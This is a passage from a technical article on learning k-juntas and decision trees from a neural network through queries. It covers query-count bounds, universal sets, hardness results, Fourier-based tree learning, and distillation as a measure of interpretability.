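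Theorem 13 also reduces how often the learner has to wait for an answer before choosing its next query. The binary searches described above need about k log d queries one after another. Bshouty and Costa first assign the variables at random to k³ bins and give every variable in a bin the same value, which turns the network into a function of only k³ bits. With probability at least 1 − 1/k, no two relevant variables share a bin, and trying several random assignments makes failure as unlikely as desired. The algorithm finds the relevant bins with short binary searches and writes a truth table for them. It then has to find the one relevant variable in each bin.

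For this last step, the algorithm can send all its queries to the network in a single batch. It gives each variable in the bin a different binary code, and in the i-th query it sets each variable to the i-th bit of its code. It keeps the variables outside the bin fixed at values for which the bin affects the output. Only one variable in the bin affects the output, so the sequence of outputs is either that variable's code or the code with every bit flipped. One extra query, with every variable in the bin set to 1, shows which it is. A bin with 10,000 variables would need only 15 queries.

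These ideas all predate 2024, and Boix-Adserà presents the proposition as a warm-up to a result on decision trees. For the binary search, Bshouty and Costa cite Blum's *Learning a Function of r Relevant Variables* (2003), a short note on learning juntas from random examples. Blum remarks in passing that queries make the problem easy and that proving this would be a good homework question.

Peter Damaschke had already published a version that never fails. As Bshouty and Costa describe it, his version replaces the random sample with a *universal set*, a fixed collection of inputs in which every choice of k variables takes all 2^k settings. After querying the whole collection, the learner knows at each stage either that no relevant variable remains or that log d more queries will find one. The collection has to be larger than the random sample because it must cover every choice of k variables,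 not just the relevant ones.

### Learn first, distill later

Boix-Adserà concludes from the proposition that extracting a k-junta adds almost no computation to training, because it takes far less time than the d^k conjectured for learning one from noisy examples. This supports an approach Boix-Adserà calls "learn first, distill later", which spends most of the computation on training a flexible general-purpose model and then extracts what it has learned in a simple form. A large institution could do the training, and others could distill the result with far fewer resources.

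The approach works because training on random examples produces a network that the learner can query on any input. The network gives an output even for an input with 5,000 of its bits changed, whose correct label may be unknown and impossible to find out.

But the saving applies only to the second stage. Training on a sparse parity still faces the d^k barrier, and Boix-Adserà cites evidence that it matches this conjectured optimum but doesn't beat it. For many other juntas, the saving is small. With enough random examples, correlation tests could recover the junta in the earlier example without training a network first.

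The truth table also describes the network, which may differ from the process that produced its training data. If the network learned the wrong rule, the algorithm recovers that rule. This suits someone auditing the network, but a scientist studying the data still has to check the table against the data. The guarantee also assumes that the network follows the same junta on random bit strings, which may look nothing like its training inputs.

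Le and Weber apply the same approach to graph problems. They describe it as a middle ground between designing a model around the known structure of a task and relying on general-purpose training alone. The second stage takes much more computation in their setting. Their algorithm's time bound grows exponentially with the number of nodes, and the algorithm relies on an assumption about what the source network's activations encode. Juntas are an unusually favourable case because recovering them requires neither that assumption nor any data.

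### From the truth table to a decision tree

A truth table is easy to turn into a decision tree. The learner picks a variable, splits the table into the rows where it is 0 and the rows where it is 1, and does the same with each half. After splitting on all k variables, each part is a single row, which becomes a leaf of the full tree of depth k.

Such a tree is no easier to read than the table. The learner can shorten it by making a leaf as soon as all the rows in a part of the table have the same output, and by never testing a variable that makes no difference within that part. Blum's version of the query algorithm builds this shorter kind of tree directly. It finds a relevant variable by binary search, puts it at the root, and repeats this on each branch with that variable fixed.

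Even then, the tree's size depends on the order of the tests. In the earlier example, a tree with x3 at the root has four leaves. With x7 at the root, both subtrees still depend on x3 and x20 and need three leaves each, so the tree has six. In Blum's version, the root tests whichever variable the search finds first.

The difference can be much larger. Suppose four address bits encode a number from 0 to 15, and the function outputs whichever of sixteen data bits has that number. This function is a junta with k = 20. A tree that reads the address first needs only one more test, so it has 32 leaves and depth 5. A tree that reads the data bits first must read all sixteen, because the address could select any of them, so it has at least 65,536 leaves. The tree with one leaf for each row of the truth table has 1,048,576.

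When k is small enough for the truth table to fit in memory, the learner can find a smallest decision tree. *Truth Table Minimization of Computational Models* (2013) cites a 1999 result that this can be done in time polynomial in the size of the table. The learner can consider every way of fixing some of the variables and leaving the rest free. If the function is then constant, a single leaf is enough. Otherwise, the learner tries each free variable as the next test, adds up the sizes of the smallest trees for that variable's two values, which it has already computed, and keeps the variable with the smallest total. There are 3^k cases, or 59,049 for k = 10 and about 3.5 billion for k = 20.

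Finding a smallest tree from the truth table is impractical when even a small tree tests many variables. A tree with 100 leaves can test 99 different variables, and its truth table would then have 2^99 rows. Starting from another tree for the same function may not help either, because Koch and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to shrink a given tree to within a certain constant factor of the smallest equivalent one.

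## How many queries are needed

For a 3-junta on 10,000 inputs, the query algorithm that draws a single random sample needs at most 102 queries to succeed with probability 99%. No algorithm can do it with fewer than 46.

An algorithm can use three resources, which are queries, computing time and samples from the input distribution D, and it may need little of one but a lot of another. The exhaustive search described earlier takes d^k time but needs only about 2^k log d random examples, according to *The Quantum Learning Menagerie* (2026), a survey of learning algorithms. Each query takes one evaluation of the network, so the query count sets a minimum running time, but the algorithm can take much longer because it may do a lot of computation between queries.

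### Counting the possible juntas

Each answer is one bit, so there are at most 2^q possible sequences of q answers. An algorithm that makes q queries can therefore output at most 2^q different functions, and these must cover all the juntas it might be given.

With 10,000 inputs, there are about 1.67 × 10^11 ways to choose three variables. Of the 256 truth tables on three variables, 218 depend on all three. That makes about 3.6 × 10^13 different juntas, slightly more than 2^45. Each query returns one bit, so the algorithm needs at least 46 queries to identify the right junta. The bound is the same if the algorithm can make random choices and fail 1% of the time. Some fixed sequence of random choices must do at least as well as the average, and with that sequence the algorithm must still identify at least 99% of the juntas, which is also more than 2^45.

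For general k, the same count gives a lower bound of order

k log d + 2^k,

which is Theorem 10 in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*. The first term is roughly the number of bits it takes to say which variables are relevant, and the second is the number of bits in the truth table. These are the figures for d = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, with one millisecond per evaluation:

| k | Queries needed by any algorithm | Queries that are enough | Time for the queries that are enough |
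|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46 | 102 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10 | 1,136 | about 8,950 | 9 seconds |
| 20 | about 1.05 million | about 9.7 million | 2.7 hours |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 11 trillion | 350 years |

For k = 40, even the minimum number of queries takes 35 years. Running a thousand copies of the network in parallel would cut that to about two weeks, but each additional relevant variable doubles the time. The truth table would fill 137 gigabytes at one bit per row.

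### Why simple juntas also need 2^k queries

Most truth tables with 2^k rows have no shorter description, so recovering them takes about 2^k queries. Some very simple functions also take about that many.

Suppose the learner already knows the k relevant variables, and knows that the network either outputs 0 everywhere or outputs 1 at exactly one setting of them. Only 2^k + 1 functions are possible, so the counting argument gives a lower bound of little more than k queries. But every query returns 0 until the learner tries the right setting, and each 0 rules out only one setting. To be right with probability at least 99% whichever of these functions the network computes, the learner needs at least 0.98 · 2^k queries.

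The 2^k term comes from requiring the right answer on every input using queries alone. Real data or a tolerance for rare errors can remove it, as with the earlier network that outputs 1 only when twenty inputs are all 1.

### The gap that remains

Bshouty and Costa's Theorem 13 gives an algorithm that uses on the order of k log d + 2^k log(1/δ) queries, which is within a factor of log(1/δ) of the counting bound. This query count holds only for δ up to 1/k, a condition that Boix-Adserà's Proposition 3.2 omits. For larger δ, the random sample must still include up to 2k particular settings, which alone raises the second term to 2^k log k. For example, when k = 20 and δ = 1/2, log(1/δ) is 1 but log k is about 4.3.

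Assigning variables to k³ bins reduces the number of rounds, meaning the times the learner must wait for answers, but doesn't improve the order of the query count. Fewer rounds save time because hardware that runs networks can usually evaluate many queries at once. With a million input variables and k = 3, ordinary binary searches take up to 60 rounds. With 27 bins, finding the relevant bins takes at most 15 rounds, and one more round identifies the variables inside them.

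### Universal sets and algorithms that never fail

A deterministic algorithm, which makes no random choices and must always be right, needs on the order of 2^k · log d queries.

Suppose the network outputs 0 on every query. The learner can conclude that the network always outputs 0 only if its queries form a universal set, meaning that they cover all 2^k settings of every set of k variables. If they miss one setting of one set, the network might output 1 only on inputs with that setting, and the learner would have seen the same answers. Choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help, because those answers are all 0.

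Universal sets can be small. For four variables and k = 2, the five inputs 0000, 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110 are enough, because any two positions show 00, 01, 10 and 11 across the list. Software testers call such a list a covering array and use it to try every combination of values for any small group of a program's settings. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives an exact formula for k = 2, which shows that 17 inputs are enough for 10,000 variables. Few exact sizes are known for larger k, and the survey's table for k = 3 has exact values only up to twelve variables.

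The known bounds on the size of the smallest universal set are far apart. *An improved Lower Bound for Local Failover in Directed Networks* (2026) quotes a minimum of about 2^(k−2) log(d − k + 1), ignoring lower-order terms. For d = 10,000 and k = 10, that is about 3,400 inputs. Drawing about 86,000 inputs at random brings the expected number of missed settings below one, so some universal set of that size must exist. The randomised algorithm needs about 8,950 queries for the same problem if a 1% chance of failure is acceptable.

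In general, the upper bound is of order k · 2^k log d, a factor of k above the lower bound. Bshouty and Costa point out that a deterministic algorithm with fewer queries would give a smaller universal set than any known, which would settle part of a long-standing problem in combinatorics.

A small universal set exists, but it still has to be constructed. The known deterministic construction that achieves k · 2^k log d inputs takes d^O(k) time, which brings back the exponent that queries were meant to remove. Hashing can reduce this time. One can build a family of about k² log d/log k ways of assigning variables to k³ bins, such that for any k variables at least one assignment puts them all in different bins. The slow construction then handles only k³ variables instead of d. The query count rises to k³ · 2^k log d, but the time falls to a polynomial in d and k^k. A third construction runs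 in time polynomial in d and 2^k, and its universal set has 2^(k + O(log² k)) · log d inputs.

### Fixing all the queries in advance

If the learner must choose every query before seeing any answer, a universal set may not be enough. For k = 1, the all-0 and all-1 inputs form a universal set. If a network outputs 0 on the first and 1 on the second, it copies one of its variables, but these two answers don't show which one. A learner that can react to the answers finds the variable with a binary search, but one that must fix its queries in advance has to give every variable a different pattern of values across them, which takes at least 14 queries for 10,000 variables.

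For larger k, a learner with fixed queries has to repeat this search many times. Take d = 10,000 and k = 10, and suppose the network outputs 1 only when x1 to x9 have one particular setting and one further variable is 1. The learner knows all this except the setting and which further variable it is. An adaptive learner sets x10 through x10000 to 1 and tries the 512 settings of the first nine variables until the output is 1. It then needs at most 14 more queries to find the last variable, for a total of 526. With fixed queries, only those that use the right setting can help identify the last variable. Since the learner doesn't know the setting, it must include 14 queries for each of the 512 possibilities, or 7,168 in all.

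Bshouty and Costa use this family of functions to prove that an algorithm that chooses all its queries in advance needs on the order of 2^k log d queries, even if it may use randomness and fail half the time. Choosing a second round of queries after seeing the answers to the first avoids most of the extra queries. They also give a two-round algorithm that runs in polynomial time and makes on the order of k log d + k² · 2^k log(1/δ) queries, for δ up to 1/k. The number of inputs, d, again appears only in the first term.

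### Query counts for decision trees

A tree with s leaves tests at most s − 1 variables, so every small tree is also a junta. Some trees require as many queries as the hardest juntas. For example, a tree that outputs 1 only when s − 1 variables are all 1 has just s leaves, but recovering it exactly takes on the order of 2^s queries.

The expensive trees are the deep ones. If two trees of depth at most r compute different functions, they disagree on at least a 2^−r share of all inputs. This is because their sum modulo 2 is a polynomial of degree at most r, and any such polynomial that is not always 0 equals 1 on at least that share. A learner that gets the error on uniform inputs below 2^−r has therefore found the function exactly. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon (2021), in *On Learning and Testing Decision Tree*, use this to recover a tree with s leaves and depth r exactly from on the order of

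s · (2^r log(s/δ) + log d)

queries. For 100 leaves, depth 7, 10,000 inputs and δ = 0.01, this is about 170,000 before constant factors, far fewer than the 2^99 rows of the truth table. The computing time is much worse. Their bound is s^O(r), and 100^7 is already 10^14.

Universal sets give a deterministic version. If two trees of depth r differ, some input reaches leaves with different outputs in the two trees. The paths to those leaves fix at most 2r variables, so a universal set for 2r variables contains an input on which the trees' outputs differ. This takes 2^(2r + o(r)) · log d queries, where o(r) is a term that grows more slowly than r.

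If a small error under D is acceptable, depth no longer affects the query count. Bshouty and Haddad-Zaknoon reduce the problem to the relevant variables with the earlier procedure that uses samples from D instead of random pairs. Its binary searches take on the order of s log d queries, and it uses on the order of (s/ε) log(s/δ) samples. Afterwards, the network with all other variables set to 0 agrees with the original except with probability ε/2, so a tree learner can work on at most s variables instead of d.

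For 100 leaves, 10,000 inputs and ε = δ = 0.01, the searches take at most about 1,400 queries. The procedure may use up to about 184,000 samples. Converting a network requires evaluating it on each sample and on its reset copy, so the samples account for most of the evaluations. Finding a tree that fits is still slow. When the depth is unrestricted, the paper's best algorithm takes time of order 2^s, up to smaller factors.

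### Trees with thresholds on real-valued features

Many practical trees test whether a number, such as an age or a temperature, is above a threshold. A finite number of queries can't determine such a threshold exactly, so research on these trees often starts from a fixed pool of n data points and counts the queries needed to learn the label of every point in it.

The simplest case is a decision stump, a tree with one test. If the learner knew which feature the stump used, it could sort the n points by that feature and find the threshold with about log n queries. Doing this for each of d features takes about d log n queries. *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* (Black, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to search all the features together. A constant number of queries either eliminates one feature or discards a constant fraction of the points for all features at once,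 so the total is of order d + log n, which is optimal. For 100 features and a million points, d log n is about 2,000 and d + log n is about 120.

Black, Mazumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Query Complexity of Learning Axis-Aligned Partitions*, extend this to trees with s leaves, provided that every leaf has its own label. Their algorithm makes

2^O(s) · (d + log n)

queries. The root of the tree splits the labels into two groups, and a learner that knew the groups could treat the root as a stump. The algorithm tries every group containing at most half of the labels, runs the stump learner, and repeats the process on the points that the stump assigns to the group. A wrong guess cannot produce a wrong label. Before the algorithm gives a set of points the same label, it queries the points with the smallest and largest value of each feature, at most 2d in all. Each leaf is a box, so if these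 points share a label, every point between them has it too.

For a decision list, a tree in which every test has a leaf on at least one side, the upper bound falls to order s²(d + log n), and the lower bound is of order s(d + log(n/s)). Both bounds grow as d + log n when s is fixed, but nobody knows how the query count for general trees must grow with s.

The condition on labels is essential. Suppose the pool consists of the points (i, −i) for whole numbers i from −n to n, and the tree outputs 1 when the first feature is at least j and the second is at least −j. Only the point (j, −j) has label 1, so the learner may have to query nearly every point to find it. The difficulty comes from the restriction to the pool, since a learner that can query any input can set the second feature to a very large number and find j by binary search on the first.

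Researchers impose this restriction because a human expert may be unable to label an artificial data point. A network returns an output for any input, so someone converting a network needs the restriction only if they don't trust its behaviour on inputs unlike real data.

### How many samples distillation needs

Samples from D can reduce the number of queries, but they are never necessary for bit strings. Boix-Adserà calls a source class *perfectly distillable* into a target class if, for every positive ε and δ, some algorithm achieves error ε with failure probability δ. The target class must stay the same as ε shrinks, so the definition doesn't cover accepting a larger tree in return for a smaller error.

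When the set of inputs is finite, perfect distillation requires no samples. Suppose there are N inputs and D is uniform. Any error below 1/N must be zero, because a single wrong input contributes 1/N. So if distillation can bring the error below any positive threshold, the target class contains an exact copy of each source function, and an algorithm can return that copy without using any data.

With infinitely many inputs, an exact copy may not exist. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the source always outputs 0. The target class contains only step functions, which output 0 up to some number i and 1 above it. No step function equals the source, but one with its step far enough out is almost always right under any particular D. The algorithm draws samples and puts the step at the largest number it sees. The error exceeds ε only if every sample misses the largest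 numbers, which together have probability above ε. With n samples the chance of this is at most (1 − ε)^n, so

n = ln(1/δ)/ε, rounded up,

samples are enough. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is 461. This is the general bound mentioned earlier, which Boix-Adserà proves for every perfectly distillable pair of classes on a countable set of inputs, one whose members can be listed in a sequence. The step functions also show that no general bound can be better by more than a constant factor.

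With no limit on computing time, the algorithm that uses no samples may compare the network with every function in the target class on all 2^d possible d-bit inputs before it finds the copy.

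## Why the architecture drops out, and where it comes back

The junta algorithms described so far do not use a network's layers, units or weights, so they work equally well on a network with one hidden layer and on a large language model, provided the network computes a k-junta.

### The simulation argument

A query algorithm's guarantee depends on the function being queried, regardless of how the answers are computed. For every k-junta f, if the algorithm receives f(x) each time it queries an input x, then with probability at least 1 − δ it outputs the relevant variables and truth table of f after at most q queries. The guarantee therefore holds for any network that computes f, since running the network on x and thresholding its output gives f(x). If each such evaluation takes time at most T, the total time is at most q · T plus the algorithm's own computation time.

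Suppose two networks compute the same function, one with a thousand weights and the other with a billion, and the algorithm makes the same random choices on both. Its first query is the same in both runs, so it gets the same answer and makes the same next query, and so on until both runs return the same table. The argument applies to any query algorithm, including those for decision trees, and to any system that answers queries correctly and repeatably. It doesn't apply to a model that samples its output at random, because the same input can give different answers.

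A learner who knows that the network is a single neuron still needs about 2^k queries in the worst case, because a neuron can compute the functions that force a learner to make that many. These are the functions that output 1 at exactly one setting of k variables. A neuron outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, so it can compute any of these functions with a weight of 1 on each variable that should be 1, a weight of −1 on each that should be 0, and a threshold equal to the number of variables that should be 1. Knowing the architecture does rule out some juntas, since a small network cannot compute all of them. A single neuron, for example, cannot compute the parity of two bits.

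### What still depends on the network

The architecture largely determines T, the time for one evaluation. The queries for a 20-junta on 10,000 inputs take 2.7 hours at a millisecond each, but 112 days at a second each.

How the input is encoded as bits can determine whether the function is a small junta. Suppose a network outputs 1 for people aged 65 or over, and ages run from 0 to 127. If seven bits give the age in binary, all seven are relevant. If each age from 1 to 127 has its own bit, which is 1 when the person is at least that old, the bit for 65 is enough to determine the output for every age. But only 128 of the 2^127 possible strings represent an age. A random query will almost certainly be contradictory, for example by describing someone as at least 80 but under 30. The network still returns an output for such a string, but its training data doesn't determine that output, which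 may depend on many other bits.

Many networks take real numbers as input, so whoever converts such a network has to choose which two values stand for 0 and 1. If those values are black and white pixels, the resulting table describes the network only on images whose pixels are all black or white.

Training also has to produce a junta, and it rarely sets a weight to exactly zero. Take a neuron with 100 input bits that gives weight 1 to x3, x7 and x20, gives weight 0.001 to each of the other 97, and outputs 1 when the sum reaches 1.95. The small weights add up to at most 0.097, too little to change the output, so the neuron computes the majority vote of three bits. If the small weights are 0.01 instead, they can add up to 0.97, and the neuron outputs 1 instead of 0 when exactly one of the three main bits is 1 and at least 95 of the others are 1. All 100 variables are then relevant, but the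 neuron differs from the majority vote on only about one input in 10^26, so a query algorithm would almost certainly return the majority vote.

### Recovering the network's own parameters

The architecture matters much more to someone who wants the network itself. Companies often let customers query a network while keeping its parameters secret, so security researchers study whether queries can reveal them. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines a network as an architecture together with its parameters. Recovering the network therefore requires either knowing the architecture or working it out too.

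In *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that uses queries to learn any ReLU network with one hidden layer. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, t), where t is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The algorithm assumes that the network has one hidden layer and that its inputs and outputs are real numbers. It returns another network with one hidden layer, whose average squared error is at most ε on Gaussian inputs.

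Along any straight line through the input space, the output of such a network consists of straight pieces, and its slope changes where a unit switches on or off. These changes carry information about the unit's weights, but binary search can fail to find them. Chen and colleagues give this example, with a single input x:

F(x) = max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − w) − max(0, 2x − 2a − w).

The function is zero except between a and a + w, where it rises to w/2 and falls back. The slope is zero at both ends of a long interval and usually at its midpoint, so checking it there doesn't reveal which half contains the bump. Finding the bump takes on the order of 1/w queries, and w can be arbitrarily small. Juntas don't have this problem because the learner starts each binary search from two inputs with different outputs, and random sampling soon finds such a pair when k is small.

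Even with one hidden layer, no bounded number of queries can recover all the weights in general, because some units may be almost identical. The algorithm therefore approximates groups of similar units with fewer units. Different weights can also give exactly the same function. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) conclude that agreement in predictions doesn't identify the parameters, because one can reorder the hidden units, or double the weights and constant going into a unit and halve the weights coming out, without changing any output. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) cites a theorem by Fefferman that exact knowledge of the function is enough to reconstruct the parameters under suitable assumptions, but a finite number of queries doesn't normally give that knowledge for a function on real numbers.

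Recent results on deeper networks are mixed. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes an earlier claim that a polynomial number of queries is enough when the attacker sees only the predicted label. In networks trained on small images, some units were active on almost every input, and switching them off could take a number of queries exponential in the network's depth. Biswas and colleagues had to give their method access to the original network's internals. Earlier attacks on convolutional networks (a standard design for images) assumed a known architecture, but Liu and colleagues recover it along with the parameters.

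A junta's explicit form is much easier to recover than a network's parameters because it is unique. Once the order of the variables is fixed, each function has one list of relevant variables and one truth table, and neither describes the hidden units. A hidden unit that never switches doesn't affect the table, but recovering the parameters includes recovering that unit's parameters too.

### Testing relevance from the weights is NP-hard

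Finding which inputs affect an arbitrary network's output is NP-hard, even given the weights. The proof turns a logical formula into a network.

Deciding from a network's weights whether an input is relevant is NP-hard. The proof reduces from satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some setting of a formula's variables makes it true. Given a formula ψ in the variables x1, …, xn, we can build a network that computes "ψ and z", where z is a new input. If no setting makes ψ true, the network always outputs 0, so z is irrelevant. If some setting makes ψ true, the output under that setting equals z, so z is relevant.

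It remains to build the network in polynomial time. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, do this with ReLU units:

| Logical operation | ReLU units |
|---|---|
| not x | max(0, 1 − x) |
| x1 and … and xn | max(0, x1 + … + xn − (n − 1)) |
| x1 or x2 | max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2)) |

The last row rewrites "x1 or x2" as "not (not x1 and not x2)". When the inputs are bits, each operation in the table outputs exactly 0 or 1, so its output can be an input to the next operation. Extra units copy a value forward when it has to skip a layer, and a final unit applies the threshold. The number of units is polynomial in the length of the formula.

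A witness makes relevance easy to confirm, so the problem is in NP as well as NP-hard. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) proves that it is just as hard for a single neuron. The proof uses subset-sum, the problem of deciding whether some of a given list of whole numbers add up to a target. Suppose a neuron has weights 3, 5, 9 and 14 on four inputs and ½ on z, and a threshold of 17¼. Setting only the first and fourth inputs to 1 gives a sum of 17 without z and 17½ with it, so z is relevant. If the threshold is 16¼, z is irrelevant despite its nonzero weight, because it could matter only if some of the other four weights added up to 16, and none do.

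For a single neuron, the problem is hard only when the weights have many digits. Barceló and colleagues show how to quickly count the input settings on which a neuron outputs 1 when its weights are small whole numbers. Comparing the counts for z = 0 and z = 1 shows whether z is relevant, because raising z can change a neuron's output in only one direction. Larger networks remain hard even with small weights, since the construction from formulas uses only the weights 0, 1, −1 and 2.

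### The promise of a small junta

This hardness result is consistent with the fast junta algorithms because those algorithms assume k is small. Suppose ψ has 300 variables and exactly one satisfying setting. The network for "ψ and z" then outputs 1 on only one of its 2^301 inputs, yet depends on all 301 variables. With k = 20, the query algorithm will almost certainly get only zeros from its queries and return the constant 0. That answer is correct on every input but one, but it wrongly implies that z is irrelevant. If ψ has only 19 variables, the network is a 20-junta and the algorithm can determine whether z is relevant, but so can trying all 524,288 settings of ψ's variables.

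Knowing the weights also gives no efficient general way to check the promise. Bassan and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network has at most k relevant variables is coNP-complete. A "no" is easy to confirm, for instance with witnesses that k + 1 variables are relevant, but a "yes" has no short proof in general unless NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt. The problem is hard even for k = 0, because a network built from ψ alone outputs 0 everywhere exactly when ψ is unsatisfiable.

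These are worst-case results, and a trained network may not resemble one built from a difficult formula. Bassan and colleagues suggest using verification tools, which try to prove properties of a network, and calling them once for each input variable. Weights can also help under a different promise. Some algorithms for decision trees read the activations and assume that they encode the steps of the tree.

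Once the tree is explicit, relevance is easy to test. A variable is relevant if and only if two leaves have different labels and their paths conflict on that variable alone. For a tree with 100 leaves, the test checks at most 4,950 pairs.

### Ordering model classes by distillation

Boix-Adserà uses distillation to compare classes of models. Class F distills into class G in polynomial time if some algorithm can convert any model in F into one in G, using time and samples polynomial in the size of the source model and the accuracy required. For networks that compute k-juntas, Boix-Adserà defines size as the number of parameters plus d plus 2^k, so the algorithm has time to write out the junta's truth table.

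Distillation is transitive. If F distills into G and G distills into H, one can convert a model from F to H by running the two algorithms in turn, each with error ε/2 and failure probability δ/2. The final model differs from the original only on inputs where at least one step introduced a difference, so the total error is at most ε. The intermediate model has polynomial size because the first algorithm runs in polynomial time.

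This lets results combine into what Boix-Adserà calls a web of reductions. Networks that compute k-juntas distill into explicit juntas, which distill into trees of depth k, so the networks distill into those trees too. The web is still small, and extending it to classes such as linear threshold functions and logical circuits is an open direction.

Agnostic distillation, which only has to match the best model in the target class, is not transitive. Suppose the class G contains only the constant 0. Every class distills agnostically into G, since 0 is the only possible answer, and G distills into any class that contains the constant 0. If the relation were transitive, agnostic distillation into every such class would be easy, even when its best model is hard to find. Distillation steps can still be chained if only the last one is agnostic.

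### Convertible and understandable

Boix-Adserà proposes treating this ordering as a theory of interpretability. If F distills efficiently into G, the models in F should count as uniformly at least as interpretable as those in G, because anyone who has a model from F can convert it and study the converted model.

When the conversion is exact, any question about the function that is easy to answer from a model in G is also easy to answer from a model in F, by converting first. For example, finding the relevant variables is easy for networks that compute small juntas, even though it is NP-hard for networks in general. An approximate conversion gives a weaker guarantee, since it can miss a variable that matters only on rare inputs.

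But the proposal also gives some odd rankings. Networks that compute k-juntas distill into explicit juntas, and the construction from formulas turns an explicit junta back into a network in time polynomial in 2^k and d. The two classes therefore rank as equally interpretable, although a person can read the eight-row table of a 3-junta and cannot read a million weights. The ordering could be read as measuring what a person could find out with a computer's help, but then people understand the network only after it is converted, and only if they can understand the result.

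A method that runs in polynomial time can still produce a tree too large for a person to read. If it turned every tree with s leaves into one with s² leaves, for example, it would replace a 100-leaf tree with one of 10,000 leaves. Ordering model classes by distillation also ignores what the variables mean. A truth table on three pixels of a photograph is short and exact, yet it may explain nothing to a reader. Boix-Adserà partly concedes this objection in a footnote, writing that distillation may leave two classes incomparable even though some users find one more interpretable. He adds that it is less clear how to build a mathematical theory for such cases.

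Barceló and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2020. They call one model class more interpretable than another if certain questions about its models are computationally easier to answer. Two such questions are how few inputs must change to alter a particular output and how few must be fixed to guarantee it. Both are harder for neural networks than for decision trees, which fits common opinion. Between trees and single neurons, the ranking depends on the question. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees an output is NP-hard for trees but easy for single neurons, while counting the input combinations that give output 1 is easy for trees but hard for single neurons. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that theirs is the definitive notion of interpretability, because most definitions refer to people and are subjective.

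*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (2024) defines interpretability relative to a chosen collection of simple hypotheses. A classifier is interpretable by that collection if a shallow tree built from those hypotheses can always approximate it accurately. The definition takes the collection as given, so people must still judge which hypotheses are simple enough to understand.

Distillation can also test a hypothesis about a trained model's structure. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) does this by distilling the model into a restricted class with that structure built in. If the distilled model reproduces the original's behaviour, the structure is sufficient to explain that behaviour. Matching outputs alone can't show that the original works the same way inside, because networks with very different internals can compute the same function.

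## Extracting decision trees from queries on uniformly random inputs

The junta algorithms finish by writing out a truth table. Even a small decision tree can test too many variables for a truth table, so the learner has to find the tree's structure another way.

Extracting a decision tree is easier if the inputs are uniformly random and a small error is acceptable. A random input reaches any particular node at depth r with probability 2^−r, so each node at depth log₂(s/ε) receives an ε/s share of the inputs. A tree with s leaves has at most s nodes at that depth, so replacing them with leaves changes the output on at most an ε share of the inputs. For s = 100 and ε = 0.01, only about the first 14 levels matter.

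### A tree as a sum of parities

Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour found a polynomial-time method in the early 1990s. It uses the fact that every Boolean function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parities. Here +1 stands for 0 and −1 stands for 1, in both the inputs and the output, so the parity of a set of variables is their product. Each parity's weight, called a Fourier coefficient, is the probability that the parity agrees with the output minus the probability that it disagrees.

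Take the function "if x1 then x2 else x3", which is the earlier example with shorter variable names.

| Parity of | Agrees with the output | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| x2 | 3/4 of the time | ½ |
| x3 | 3/4 of the time | ½ |
| x1 and x3 | 3/4 of the time | ½ |
| x1 and x2 | 1/4 of the time | −½ |
| any other set | 1/2 of the time | 0 |

The function is therefore

½·x2 + ½·x3 + ½·x1·x3 − ½·x1·x2.

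For the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, the values are −1, +1 and −1. The sum is ½ − ½ + ½ + ½ = 1, which stands for the bit 0, the value of x2.

The squares of the coefficients of a Boolean function add up to 1. For a tree with s leaves, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to at most s. To see why, take a leaf at depth r. The function that equals 1 on inputs that reach this leaf and 0 elsewhere is a product of r factors of the form (1 + xi)/2 or (1 − xi)/2. Multiplying it out gives 2^r parities with coefficients ±2^−r, whose absolute values add up to 1. The tree is the sum of s such functions, each multiplied by its leaf's label, 1 or −1.

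A limited number of large coefficients therefore describe the tree almost completely. If the learner drops every coefficient smaller than ε/s in absolute value, the squares of the dropped coefficients sum to at most (ε/s) · s = ε, and at most s²/ε coefficients remain.

### Finding the large coefficients

A function of 100 variables has 2^100 coefficients, so the learner cannot estimate them one at a time. Kushilevitz and Mansour's search splits them into groups, first by whether a coefficient's set of variables contains x1, then by whether it contains x2, and so on. At each stage it estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group and drops any group whose sum is too small for the group to contain a large coefficient.

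With queries, the learner can estimate such a sum without knowing the coefficients. Suppose the group consists of all sets whose members among the first j variables are exactly the set A. The learner draws two inputs with independent random values on the first j variables and the same random values on all the others. It multiplies the two outputs by each other and by the parity over A of each input. The average of this product over many pairs estimates the sum of the squares in the group, because every other combination of coefficients averages to zero. This method needs queries because random examples would almost never include two inputs that agree on all the later variables.

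In the example, splitting on x1 gives two groups with a sum of ½ each. Splitting on x2 then gives four groups with a sum of ¼ each, and every later split leaves one half of each group empty. The search never has more than four groups to split, so with 100 variables it makes at most 800 estimates. In general, since all the squares add up to 1, at most 1/β groups can have a sum of β or more at any stage.

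Each estimate in the example has to distinguish ¼ from 0. For all 800 estimates to be right with probability 99%, each needs about 1,500 pairs of queries, which makes about 2.4 million queries in total. The junta algorithm needs fewer than a hundred for the same function. The Fourier method is worthwhile only for trees with too many variables for a truth table, and the number of queries it needs grows steeply for those trees too. For s = 100 and ε = 0.01, the smallest coefficients that matter are 0.0001. Their squares are 10^−8, and detecting a sum of squares that small by plain averaging takes on the order of 10^16 pairs of queries.

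### Accurate predictions, but no tree

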